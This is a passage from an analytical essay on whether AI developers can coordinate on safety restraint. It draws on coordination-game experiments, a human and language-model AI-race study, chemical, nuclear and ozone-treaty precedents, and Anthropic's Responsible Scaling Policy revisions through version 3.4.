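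In another version, students could set the penalty themselves. They could have made change easier by lowering it, but they raised it over time, especially after paying large penalties. The average tipping point was 40%, and only one group in six changed.

Andreoni and colleagues also tried to help groups change while keeping the tipping point at 43%.

| Version | Groups that changed, out of six |
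|---|---|
| No help | 0 |
| Faster news of what others chose | 1 |
| Reward for the earliest adopters of the winning colour | 3 |
| Smaller groups | 3 |
| Information about typical preferences, taken from other groups | 4 |
| Poll of the group's own preferences | 5 |

With six groups per version, a difference between three and none could be due to chance, but one between five and none probably isn't. The poll showed students how many others wanted to change, without altering the payoffs. Faster news reduced the number of attempts, apparently because potential leaders learned sooner that most people were still choosing blue. Monitoring could have the same effect on AI developers if it showed that most rivals were not restraining themselves.

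Andreoni and colleagues report that their model also predicts the outcomes of all of Centola and colleagues' groups. This supports the threshold account, although it is a reanalysis of data from the original naming experiment. *Time Lag and Communication in Changing Unpopular Norms* (Gërxhani and Bruggeman, 2015) identifies delay as a further obstacle. In its experiment, groups were more likely to keep an unpopular norm if there was a delay between supporting a change and the change itself. Communication helped people choose better norms, but not reliably when they were very unsure whether the change would happen. A pledge to restrain at some future level of AI capability involves such a delay.

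### Choosing between a dilemma and a tipping game

These were all coordination games. Barrett and Dannenberg (2015), in *Tipping versus Cooperating to Supply a Public Good*, compared a coordination game, which they called a tipping game, with a social dilemma. Students in groups of five each decided whether to contribute to a common project. In the dilemma, everybody received 2 tokens for each contributor, and those who did not contribute also kept 5 tokens. In the tipping game, those who did not contribute kept their 5 tokens but received nothing from the project. In another version of the tipping game, contributing cost 2 tokens more. The difference that contributing made to a student's own payoff was as follows.

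| Number of others contributing | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Payoff to each if all contribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemma | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 | 10 |
| Tipping game | −3 | −1 | +1 | +3 | +5 | 10 |
| Costlier tipping game | −5 | −3 | −1 | +1 | +3 | 8 |

In all three games, each student got 5 if nobody contributed. Each group voted publicly four times on which game to play, and played the chosen game for five rounds after each vote. Twenty groups chose between the dilemma and the cheaper tipping game. Eleven picked the tipping game at the first vote, and the other nine switched to it at the second. Nobody gave up anything by switching, since full cooperation paid 10 in both games.

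Another 20 groups chose between the dilemma and the costlier tipping game. All started with the dilemma, and ten never left it. Contributions in the dilemma fell from 62% in the first round to 5% in the twentieth. In groups that chose the tipping game, all five members were contributing by the end of each set of rounds, and they earned 8 tokens each. Groups that chose the dilemma could have earned 10 each but usually got much less.

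Early success in the dilemma made matters worse, because groups that cooperated fairly well at first were less likely to leave it. Similarly, a voluntary AI pledge that works tolerably well for a year or two could weaken the case for a less ambitious rule that would last.

Since groups chose their own game, the ones that switched may simply have been more cooperative. To check this, Barrett and Dannenberg looked at students who voted for the dilemma both before and after their group outvoted them. Three quarters of these students earned more in the tipping game. This result is suggestive (p = 0.06), but it is in the same direction as the comparison between groups.

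The tipping games worked because people who did not contribute got no share of the project. Barrett and Dannenberg have international treaties in mind, including those on ozone. A limit on emissions leaves the dilemma unchanged, but a required technology can become more useful to each country as others adopt it. AI restraint is harder to design this way because a lower risk of disaster benefits companies that race as well as those that hold back. Those that hold back would have to share something they could withhold from the rest, such as access to certain customers or the results of safety research.

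### People in an AI race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, had people play a version of Han and colleagues' race. Of 471 people recruited through the website Prolific, 340 finished. They played in pairs, each in the role of a company, and chose safe or unsafe development in every round. Safe development moved a player forward one step, while unsafe development moved them one and a half steps and earned them 1.4 more points per round.

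The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, for an average of nine. The player in front won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Only winners could then suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The risk was proportional to the winner's share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

A single round is a deadlock, as in Han and colleagues' model, but the setback changes this over the whole race. If both players are always safe, they tie, and each expects 50 points from the prize and 9 from the rounds (1 per round), for a total of 59. If both are always unsafe, they get 2 points per round, so each expects 68 points (50 + 18) multiplied by the chance of avoiding a setback. Joint safety is therefore better for both once the maximum risk exceeds about 13%.

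The next table gives the expected payoffs for players who keep to one course. The experiment did not include the 30% case.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe, facing safe | Safe, facing unsafe | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 | Deadlock |
| 30% | 59 | 47.6 | 85.1 | 5.4 | Social dilemma |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 | Assurance game |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 | Assurance game |

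The dilemma ends at a risk of about 52%, where exploiting a safe rival no longer gives a higher payoff than joint safety. From there to about 92%, joint safety and joint unsafe play are both stable. In the table's two assurance games, a player should play safe only if at least 68% sure that the rival will too when the risk is 60%, but needs to be only 3% sure when the risk is 90%.

Players could also switch between safe and unsafe moves from round to round, which makes safety more fragile. One unsafe round is enough to beat a rival that is always safe, and it carries little risk of a setback. *Falling Behind* therefore also considers players who copy their rival's previous move. Of its four simple strategies, only starting safe and then copying is stable at 90%. At 10% and 60%, only strategies that start with an unsafe move are stable.

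People responded to the risk much less than these calculations would suggest. After the first round, they chose unsafe work 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%. The researchers had wrongly predicted that people would choose safe work more often at 90% than at 60%. Participants' appetite for risk, measured by a choice of gambles before the race, did not predict their behaviour.

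The best predictor of a player's choice was the rival's previous move. An unsafe move by the rival more than doubled the odds that the player would choose unsafe work next. This fits an assurance game, but it also fits retaliation in a repeated dilemma.

The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker. After a round in which both players had been safe, each step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of unsafe play. That result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis excluded players' first-round choices. When a player had just made an unsafe move, the estimates if anything point the other way, with leaders more likely to play unsafe again. The researchers found these patterns after their planned tests had failed, and they describe them as associations, not causal effects. It is therefore plausible that people who fall behind take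 more risks, but this hypothesis needs a new experiment.

A shared danger may affect behavior more than a private one. *Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms* reports a 30-day game in which participants had to cooperate to avoid a collective loss. Higher risk led to stronger norms of cooperation, and those norms held up better when the risk later changed. In the AI race experiment, by contrast, each player's unsafe choices endangered only that player's own earnings.

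### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) reports how language models played the race against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds of two-player races, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose unsafe work 17% of the time, compared with 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33% for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano chose it 54% of the time, close to the human figure of 56%. Three Gemini models from Google ranged from 73% to 83%.

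The models played very differently from one another, which these averages don't show. GPT-5-nano was about equally cautious at every level of risk. Claude Opus 5 was almost always unsafe at low risk and almost never at high risk, which is roughly the best strategy given the payoffs, but people did not play that way. Claude Sonnet 5 resembled people in that its rival's previous move was the best predictor of its next one. People varied far more than any single model. An algorithm sorted the sequences of play into eleven common patterns, and all eleven occurred among the human players, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three.

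Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players, using the two OpenAI models. In Han and colleagues' theoretical model, extra competitors make safety harder to sustain, but unsafe play in these races did not rise steadily as players were added. GPT-5-nano's rate of unsafe play rose from 16% to 27% and then fell to 22%, while GPT-5.4-nano's stayed between 84% and 87%. This is a poor test of the theory, because adding players also changed the payoffs and the length of the instructions.

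The character a model was told to play mattered much more. Playing a very risk-tolerant executive instead of a very cautious one raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A model's choices in this game are therefore weak evidence of any settled attitude to risk.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not among those compared with people. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17%of the time. Larger models may do better, but a model can make a choice that looks sensible without calculating its expected payoff.

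### From players to companies

These experiments cannot show which game frontier developers are in, because the researchers chose the payoffs. They show how people behave under given payoffs, and companies may behave differently. A student playing for a few euros loses little by being generous, whereas a company's directors answer to investors and may have billions at stake. But companies also know who their rivals are, can negotiate and sign contracts, and expect to deal with one another for years, while the players in the AI race experiment were anonymous strangers. It is therefore hard to say whether companies would show more or less restraint than the participants did.

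Differences between versions of the same experiment are more informative than the percentages. Barrett and Dannenberg's groups are close in size to the set of frontier developers, and their contributions collapsed in one game and reached 100% in another because the payoffs differed. Applying this result to developers requires only that executives, like students, respond to what they stand to gain, although the AI race experiment suggests that people may respond weakly when the payoffs are hard to work out.

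Language models are a poor substitute for company boards, particularly when one sentence in the instructions can reverse their behaviour. Their choices would matter more directly if companies delegated competitive decisions to them. A company's instructions to its model would then be part of the company's decision about restraint.

The poll in Andreoni and colleagues' experiment is the easiest of these measures to try on real companies. Each developer could state privately whether it would hold back if specified rivals did, and a third party could publish the total. Learning that most are willing could be enough to get developers to start holding back, but only if they are in an assurance game.

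## Chemical safety, nuclear power and the ozone treaty

Three older attempts at restraint have lasted more than 35 years, long enough for researchers to study how they turned out. American chemical companies adopted a voluntary safety code, the owners of nuclear plants set up their own inspection body, and governments signed a treaty to phase out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. No experimenter set the payoffs in these cases, so researchers have to infer them from who joined, how members then behaved, and what holdouts lost.

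### A reputation held in common

In December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The accident hurt other chemical companies too. Insurers grew reluctant to cover chemical operations, even those that posed no danger to the public.

*Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) used share prices to measure how much one company's accident hurt the others. It covered 92 accidents at chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000, excluding Bhopal, and tracked other companies' shares over the five days after each one. Before Bhopal, the average accident cost companies in the same branch of the industry about 0.3% of their market value. Between Bhopal and the end of 1989, it cost them about 1.1%.

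In Han and colleagues' model of the AI race, a developer gains when its rival is exposed, but investors in chemical companies expected rivals to lose. Barnett and King cite a similar finding that when Ford or Chrysler issued a recall, General Motors lost more than the company that issued it.

A company that shares a reputation with its rivals wants them to be careful, but it has less reason to be careful itself. If the industry's image improves, a company that spent nothing on safety benefits along with those that paid. In Schelling's graph, the payoff lines for careful and careless companies both rise as more companies take care, and the gap between them need not change. The exception is a company so large that it would bear much of the damage from its own carelessness.

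### Responsible Care

The chemical industry's main American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, launched the Responsible Care code in 1989 and required all its members to adopt it. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the code listed more than 100 management practices but set no target for emissions, so a company could meet the requirement to cut waste by using less office paper. Companies assessed their own progress. The association had never expelled a member for falling short, and one of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". It lacked sanctions partly because antitrust law often prevents competitors from punishing one another.

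King and Lenox could test the code because US law makes factories report their releases of toxic chemicals. Their data covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with those expected for its size and branch of the industry. They then checked whether the association's members improved faster than non-members.

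Members did not improve faster than non-members, and in the simpler of two analyses they improved more slowly. In the other analysis, which controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap was not statistically significant, largely because few companies joined or left during the period. King and Lenox are therefore more confident that the code did not help than that it did harm. The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the decade, but the companies whose improvement sped up after 1990 were non-members. King and Lenox suggest the code may have drawn outside attention to the companies that had not signed it.

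Large and well-known companies, which had the most reputation to lose, were more likely to join, as expected. But so were companies that polluted more than others of their size and type. Some of these may have joined because membership made careless companies harder to tell from careful ones.

If heavy polluters also find it harder to improve, comparing members with non-members will make the code look worse than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this, partly by predicting each company's membership from the characteristics of its other plants. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants. Their earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, found no significant average effect on pollution per employee. The estimated effect depends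 on the method, but neither version found that the code reduced pollution on average.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66, which is still an improvement. A plausible reason why accidents would fall when pollution did not is that a company pays for its own accidents, so advice on preventing them was worth following whatever other companies did. In Barnett and King's data, an average accident cost the company about 1.4% of its market value, and a worker's death cost it a further 2.6%.

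#### Who benefited from the code

After 1989, the average accident did almost no damage to other companies' share prices. Barnett and King checked whether memories of Bhopal had faded, and found that the time since the disaster did not explain the change. The damage fell because accidents at members' plants alarmed investors less than before. Members had opened their plants to visitors and coordinated their response to emergencies, and the association had spent millions on advertising.

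But when a member had an accident, other members' shares were no better protected than those of companies outside the code. The benefit went to members and non-members alike, as in a social dilemma. Lenox (2006), in *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation*, likewise found that companies seemed to take part to sustain a programme that benefited everyone, rather than for a reward reserved for members.

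Membership grew slowly. In King and Lenox's sample it rose from 130 companies in 1990 to 160 in 1996, still only about a tenth of the total, although these were large companies that owned a third of the plants. In Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's draft, a plant was more likely to belong to a member if more of the other plants in its branch did. This hints that adoption encouraged adoption, but they note that it could reflect either pressure to join or some feature of the branch that made the code attractive to everyone in it. Either way, signing required little of a company. By 2000, the chemical industries of 45 countries had adopted versions of the code, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, but this shows little about restraint because signatories decided for themselves what they had promised.

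#### Outside certification

King and Lenox proposed that such a code needs penalties from "informed outsiders", who can check a company's performance and have no stake in hiding it. The association partly met this condition by introducing outside audits in 2005 and requiring every member to complete one by the end of 2007. In an essay for Dartmouth's business school, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King welcomed the change and saw signs that it was working.

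Later studies did not find the expected improvement. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents either.

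These results do not refute King and Lenox's proposal, because the auditors checked management systems rather than emissions. An earlier draft by Vidovic and colleagues (2013) explains that certification required a company to have a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, but did not set a level of emissions. A heavy polluter with such a system could therefore pass. By then the code also added less to what the law required. Laws and regulations covered 13% of its original activities in 1988 and 75% by 2002, so most of what had been voluntary was now compulsory for members and non-members alike.

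### Nuclear owners as hostages

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The companies that owned America's nuclear plants responded that year by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams of experienced staff, many from other companies' plants, to inspect and grade each plant. INPO's first chairman said that each licensed owner was "a hostage of each other licensee". An accident at one plant could turn the public and the regulator against all of them. The political scientist Joseph Rees's book about INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), takes its title from the chairman's remark.

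Owners who are hostages to one another's accidents can face a tipping point, but only under certain conditions. Suppose there are six owners, and each has a 30% chance of a serious accident if careless and none if careful. Being careful costs an owner 5. A single accident anywhere costs every owner 20, and further accidents add nothing because the industry is already ruined. If the other five are careless, one owner's care is worth only about 1 to that owner, since somebody else will probably have an accident anyway. If the other five are careful, it is worth 6. The net benefit of care therefore rises from about −4 to +1. It is still −0.8 when only four of the others are careful, so a committed minority could not bring in the rest.

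If accidents are rare, the benefit of one owner's care hardly depends on whether the others are careful. With a 1% chance of an accident per careless owner, that benefit is only about 5% greater when the other five owners are careful than when none of them are. Owners of nuclear plants had good reason to worry about one another, but that alone would not have led careless owners to take more care.

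INPO had two sources of outside pressure, an insurer and a regulator. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer set up by the plant owners after Three Mile Island, requires the companies it covers to belong to INPO and considers INPO's grades when setting premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can close a plant. According to King and Lenox, INPO had twice shown the commission its assessment of a member. The commission then did its own inspection, and in one case it ordered a shutdown. INPO rarely needed to call on the commission, which Rees calls a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", because owners knew that it could.

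Both penalties worked more like a flat reward for restraint than a tipping mechanism, because a badly run plant faced higher premiums and possible closure however many of its peers were well run. Being careful also cost these companies less than it would have cost most businesses, because regulation limited competition between them. A utility that shut a reactor for repairs did not usually lose customers to a less careful one.

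Rees considers INPO highly successful, but this is hard to test. Nearly every owner joined at about the same time, so there is no group of non-members to compare them with. INPO also wasn't the only influence on safety. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* credits protest movements with starting the industry's safety culture, and describes more regulation and tougher enforcement after 1979. The United States had not had another accident on that scale by 2009, but Lyman (2009), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, considered the number of serious near misses alarming. Before the worst recent one, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 2002, the commission had let the plant delay a shutdown for an inspection, which shows that the regulator behind INPO could be lenient too.

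### Trade and the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 committed governments to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and air conditioners. CFCs damage the ozone layer wherever they are released, so each country benefits from every other country's cuts. On its own, this would make cutting CFCs a social dilemma.

The economist Scott Barrett argues that the ozone treaty overcame the social dilemma by restricting trade. Members could not trade CFCs, or products that used them, with countries outside the treaty. According to the summary of his argument in Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, every new member shrank the market left to outsiders, until staying out cost more than joining.

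The restriction also hurts members, because a country that joins early gives up trade with every country that has not joined. Suppose there are six countries, each of which loses 4 more from restraint than it gains from its own cuts, and trade between any two is worth 2 to each. A country that joins when k others are members gains trade worth 2k and loses trade worth 2(5 − k). The first two rows of the next table show the payoff gap between joining and staying out, with and without this rule.

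| Number of other members (k) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trade rule, restraint costs 4 | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Trade rule, restraint costs 4 | −14 | −10 | −6 | −2 | +2 | +6 |
| Trade rule, restraint costs 1 | −11 | −7 | −3 | +1 | +5 | +9 |
| No trade rule, restraint gains 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

The rule makes universal membership stable, but it also makes going first much more expensive. The Montreal Protocol dealt with this by taking effect only once at least eleven countries, accounting for two thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. The trade restrictions came later still, so no country had to cut itself off from the rest of the market alone. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) concludes that linking trade to a public good produces, at best, a coordination game. Their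 earlier experiment suggests that this can be enough, because groups that chose a tipping game reached full cooperation.

Members could impose the penalty through their own customs services, without a world authority. They also had a selfish reason to impose it, because cheap CFCs imported from non-members would undercut their own manufacturers.

The rival explanation is that restraint was cheap, or even profitable, for the countries that mattered most. *Global Climate Policy Durability Amid American Backtracking* points out that some manufacturers, including major American ones, were already developing and patenting substitutes. They stood to gain from a treaty that made the rest of the world need those substitutes. A government might also have wanted to cut CFCs to protect its own people from skin cancer. The last row of the table represents such a country, which joins regardless of what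 others do.

That explanation fits the countries where these manufacturers were based better than it fits poorer countries with no substitutes to sell. The treaty offered poorer countries training, extra time and money from a Multilateral Fund. The fund made joining more attractive, though its payments, unlike the loss of trade, did not have to grow as more countries joined. A game-theoretic study, *Who will win the ozone game?*, argues that the poorer countries' ten-year grace period made the agreement less stable, and that payments and sanctions could together sustain cooperation.

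We can't tell from membership figures how much each feature contributed, because governments adopted the features within a few years of one another. But the explanations are compatible. In the example, when substitutes reduce the cost of restraint from 4 to 1, a country wants to join once three others have, rather than four. Cheap substitutes would have made Barrett's mechanism easier to trigger, and may have made it unnecessary for some countries.

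### What AI companies have in common with these industries

The frontier developers have an advantage over the chemical industry because there are fewer of them. One company among six has much more influence on its industry's reputation than one among 1,500. King and Lenox thought that a company as prominent as DuPont had enough at stake to join Responsible Care whatever the others did. Every frontier developer may have enough at stake to join a similar program, but it might do no more than join.

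AI developers also compete far more directly than nuclear utilities did. A developer that delays a model can lose customers within weeks, so a penalty large enough to discipline a reactor's owner might be too small to discipline a developer.

A serious AI accident would probably be visible, and the public might blame the whole industry, as it blamed the chemical industry after Bhopal. The precautions that prevent accidents are much harder to see. American factories had to publish their emissions, plant by plant, which allowed researchers to show that Responsible Care had not cut pollution. Without comparable figures, an AI industry could repair its reputation through openness and public relations while its members took no more care than before. Certification might not reveal this if it checked only that a company had procedures, as the chemical audits did.

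Frontier developers have no common insurer like the nuclear owners' mutual. Such an insurer could charge more for careless work without waiting for an accident or a new law, but it would need a way to judge the risk. INPO's inspectors did this for the nuclear insurer.

Developers depend on trade because they need advanced chips, data centres and access to large markets. But they cannot safely agree to cut off a holdout, because antitrust law restricts joint boycotts, as it restricted the chemical association's penalties. A government could exclude a holdout by admitting to its market only developers that meet a safety standard. The holdout would lose access to more markets as more governments adopted the standard, but not as more developers complied. A tipping point like the Montreal Protocol's is therefore more likely among governments than among developers.

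## Anthropic's pledge to pause, 2023 to 2026

In September 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, became the first frontier developer to publish conditions under which it would stop developing AI. In February 2026 it withdrew the promise to stop, arguing that a company that paused alone might hand the lead to less careful rivals. It is hard to tell whether those rivals would have paused too if Anthropic had promised to stop on different terms.

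### If-then commitments

Anthropic built its Responsible Scaling Policy on if-then commitments. If a model reached a given capability, specific safeguards had to be in place. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes the central sentence from 2023, in which Anthropic promised to stop scaling up its models, or to hold back new ones, if its ability to build them outran its ability to meet the matching safety requirements.

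Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. It required the third level, ASL-3, once a model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make weapons, such as biological weapons. ASL-3 included filters to block dangerous requests and answers, and security to prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes what Anthropic promised to do if these safeguards were late. Anthropic could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If it could not, it would replace the model with a less capable one, or delete the weights if it could not secure them. It would also pause training any equally capable model until its security met the standard.

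Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had hoped the policy would force its own staff to treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model. It had also hoped to start what it called a "race to the top", in which market-like pressure leads rivals to match one company's responsible practice. Anthropic had expected that it might be unable to meet the policy's highest levels alone, but hoped that by then the dangers would be clear enough for governments to help.

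Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025 and found that it could do so alone, at reasonable cost, but it had loosened some of its promises along the way. It had promised to define the tests for each new level by the time it reached the level below. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), it dropped this promise in March 2025, on the grounds that capabilities do not arrive in neat levels. In the same month that it activated ASL-3, it also widened the group of insiders whom ASL-3 security did not have to stop, arguing that the few employees able to steal a model added little to the risk.

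### Twelve frameworks and fewer promises to stop

OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon adopted broadly similar frameworks. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish one, and four more joined them later. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 had done so. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not, including Mistral and Zhipu AI, and two that had published something narrower, IBM and Samsung. The number with a published framework was still 12 in March 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund, researchers at the think tank GovAI.

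Publishing a framework does not bind a company to stop. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve policies and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six had both (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42), and Cohere had neither.

Even these counts include weak commitments. NVIDIA only mentions "mechanisms to pause development when necessary". Naver says that there may, in theory, be systems it should not deploy. OpenAI promises to halt development at its highest capability level until it has specified adequate safeguards, but its leadership makes the final decision on deployment and can accept any remaining risk. Microsoft and G42 promise more directly to pause development if they cannot meet certain requirements. All twelve companies also provide for revising their policies.

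Anthropic counts the spread of frameworks as a success for the race to the top, and notes that some companies have added filters like its own against biological weapons. Its example may well have helped. But governments were also pressing companies for frameworks at Seoul, and laws in California, New York and the European Union have since required large developers to publish them. Publishing a framework was also easy, since the hard part, stopping, lay in the future. The twelve documents are therefore weak evidence that any of these companies would stop because others had.

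### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic attributed the change to a "collective action problem". It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

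In its announcement, Anthropic said three problems had together made the old policy unworkable. First, the test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high. Second, governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, one company might be unable to build the safeguards for the higher levels. Anthropic cited RAND's judgment that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

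The last reason is only partly about rivals. If nobody can build the required security, a company that keeps its word must pause for years whether or not others join it. But how much security is required depends partly on who else takes part. Anthropic notes in version 3.0 that parties to a credible industry-wide safety regime would not need to treat one another as possible thieves. Each additional party, particularly a state, would then make restraint less burdensome for the rest. This is one of the few places in the dispute where the payoff gap plausibly rises with adoption.

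Anthropic did not lower any safeguards already in use. It promised to keep its ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals did, but it moved stronger measures, such as security against theft by state-level attackers, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. It also introduced a public roadmap of safety goals, which it called non-binding, and a Risk Report every three to six months. If Anthropic goes ahead largely because rivals' models mean that it adds little to the danger, it must describe how its safeguards compare with theirs and what it has done to encourage regulation. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to choose the board, must then approve the report.

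### Three promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic replaced its general promise to pause with three narrower promises in an appendix about competitors. The first two apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defined in version 3.0 as those able to achieve in one year what would take two years at the 2018–2024 pace of AI progress.

The first applies when Anthropic has such a model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. Anthropic will then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The most it can lose by waiting is therefore its lead. Similarly, in *Racing to the Precipice*, a leader facing hostile rivals takes no more precautions than its lead allows. Anthropic's delay gives its rivals no reason to hold back, because the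 delay ends sooner if they catch up.

The third applies when a competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay a model to do so. Williams and Freund welcome this as support for a race to the top. Matching competitors' safeguards could spread useful techniques quickly, but low-cost practices also spread in a social dilemma.

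The second promise is the one that fits an assurance game. It applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors that have highly capable models, or are close to having them, can make strong arguments that they have contained the risk. Anthropic will then match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay its own models until it can. A company that makes this promise is willing to accept the disadvantages of restraint, but only if all of these competitors do too.

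If every developer made the same promise, they could all keep it whether they were all being careful or all racing, since each would be waiting for evidence about the others. The promise could help keep a safe industry safe, but it gives no developer a reason to be the first to slow down.

#### Why strong evidence is hard to get

Anthropic could not safely make this promise on weaker evidence, because in an assurance game the worst outcome for a company is to restrain itself while a rival only pretends to. But Anthropic cannot see most of the evidence it needs. Rivals may be using stronger models internally than they have released, and they keep details of their security secret for good reason. Anthropic concedes in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell which case applies and will have to use its judgement.

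The requirement to know about *all* relevant competitors makes this much harder. Suppose there are five, all of them careful, and Anthropic has an 80% chance of getting strong evidence about each. If those chances are independent, it has only a 33% chance of getting strong evidence about all five. If the chance for each is 95%, the chance for all five is 77%. A single careless competitor would also release Anthropic from the promise.

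The old policy also had an exception for careless rivals, and Williams and Freund trace how it changed between versions. In 2023, the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent measures. Anthropic would then acknowledge the danger and press the US government for regulation.

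If Anthropic knew exactly what its rivals were doing, the 2024 exception and the 2026 promise would lead to similar conduct in a close race. Anthropic would restrain itself if every rival did, and could stop if one did not. But usually no one knows whether every rival is showing restraint, so the two rules' opposite defaults matter a great deal. The 2024 rule kept Anthropic restrained unless it could point to a careless rival, whereas the 2026 rule leaves it free to go ahead unless it can show that no rival is careless.

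#### What a promise to match does for a rival

Even with perfect evidence, one company's promise to match may not change what its rivals want. In the six-developer example, restraint lowers a company's own payoff by 4 and raises each other company's by 2. Suppose Anthropic promises to restrain only if the other five do, and four of them already are. The fifth rival gets 18 by staying out. If it joins, Anthropic does too, and the rival gets 16. That is more than the 14 it would get by joining without Anthropic, but still less than it gets by staying out. If another rival is also staying out, the promise adds nothing to the payoff from joining, because Anthropic would not restrain either way.

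Several such promises could change the game. If four of the six companies made them and all six were restraining, any company that quit would cause at least three others to quit too. It would get at most 14, compared with 16 for staying. Universal restraint would then be stable, though so would universal racing. With only three such promises, each company that made one would do equally well by quitting or staying. This assumes that companies can see one another's conduct and believe one another's promises.

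An unconditional pause gives rivals even less reason to join, because each gets a payoff of 2 whether it restrains or not. Mowshowitz argues that if Anthropic went first to bring others along, it should have stated its conditions at the start, which would have given others more reason to follow. On this view the 2026 promise is better designed, but Anthropic had just withdrawn its previous one.

#### Changes up to version 3.4

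Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. Anthropic (2026) describes version 3.1, from 2 April, as mostly a clarification. The company made explicit that it could pause even when the policy did not require it, as had always been the case. In late April, version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the choice of reviewers. In May, version 3.3 revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

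Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, keeps the three promises about competitors unchanged. Its appendix now adds that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the promises do not cover. Anthropic still has no duty to stop in the most important of those cases, a close race in which at least one rival is careless.

Anthropic changed the threshold that the first two promises depend on. The threshold is now met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that plausibly owes much to automated research. Under version 3.4, steady or slowing progress does not meet the second test, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. That narrows the circumstances in which Anthropic must wait for anyone.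 A November 2026 copy of METR's *Published company policies* lists no version after 3.4.

### Other companies' competitor clauses

OpenAI added its own exception in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic dropped the pause. Fortune (2025) reported that the exception drew criticism. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* lets the company lower its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has built or released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

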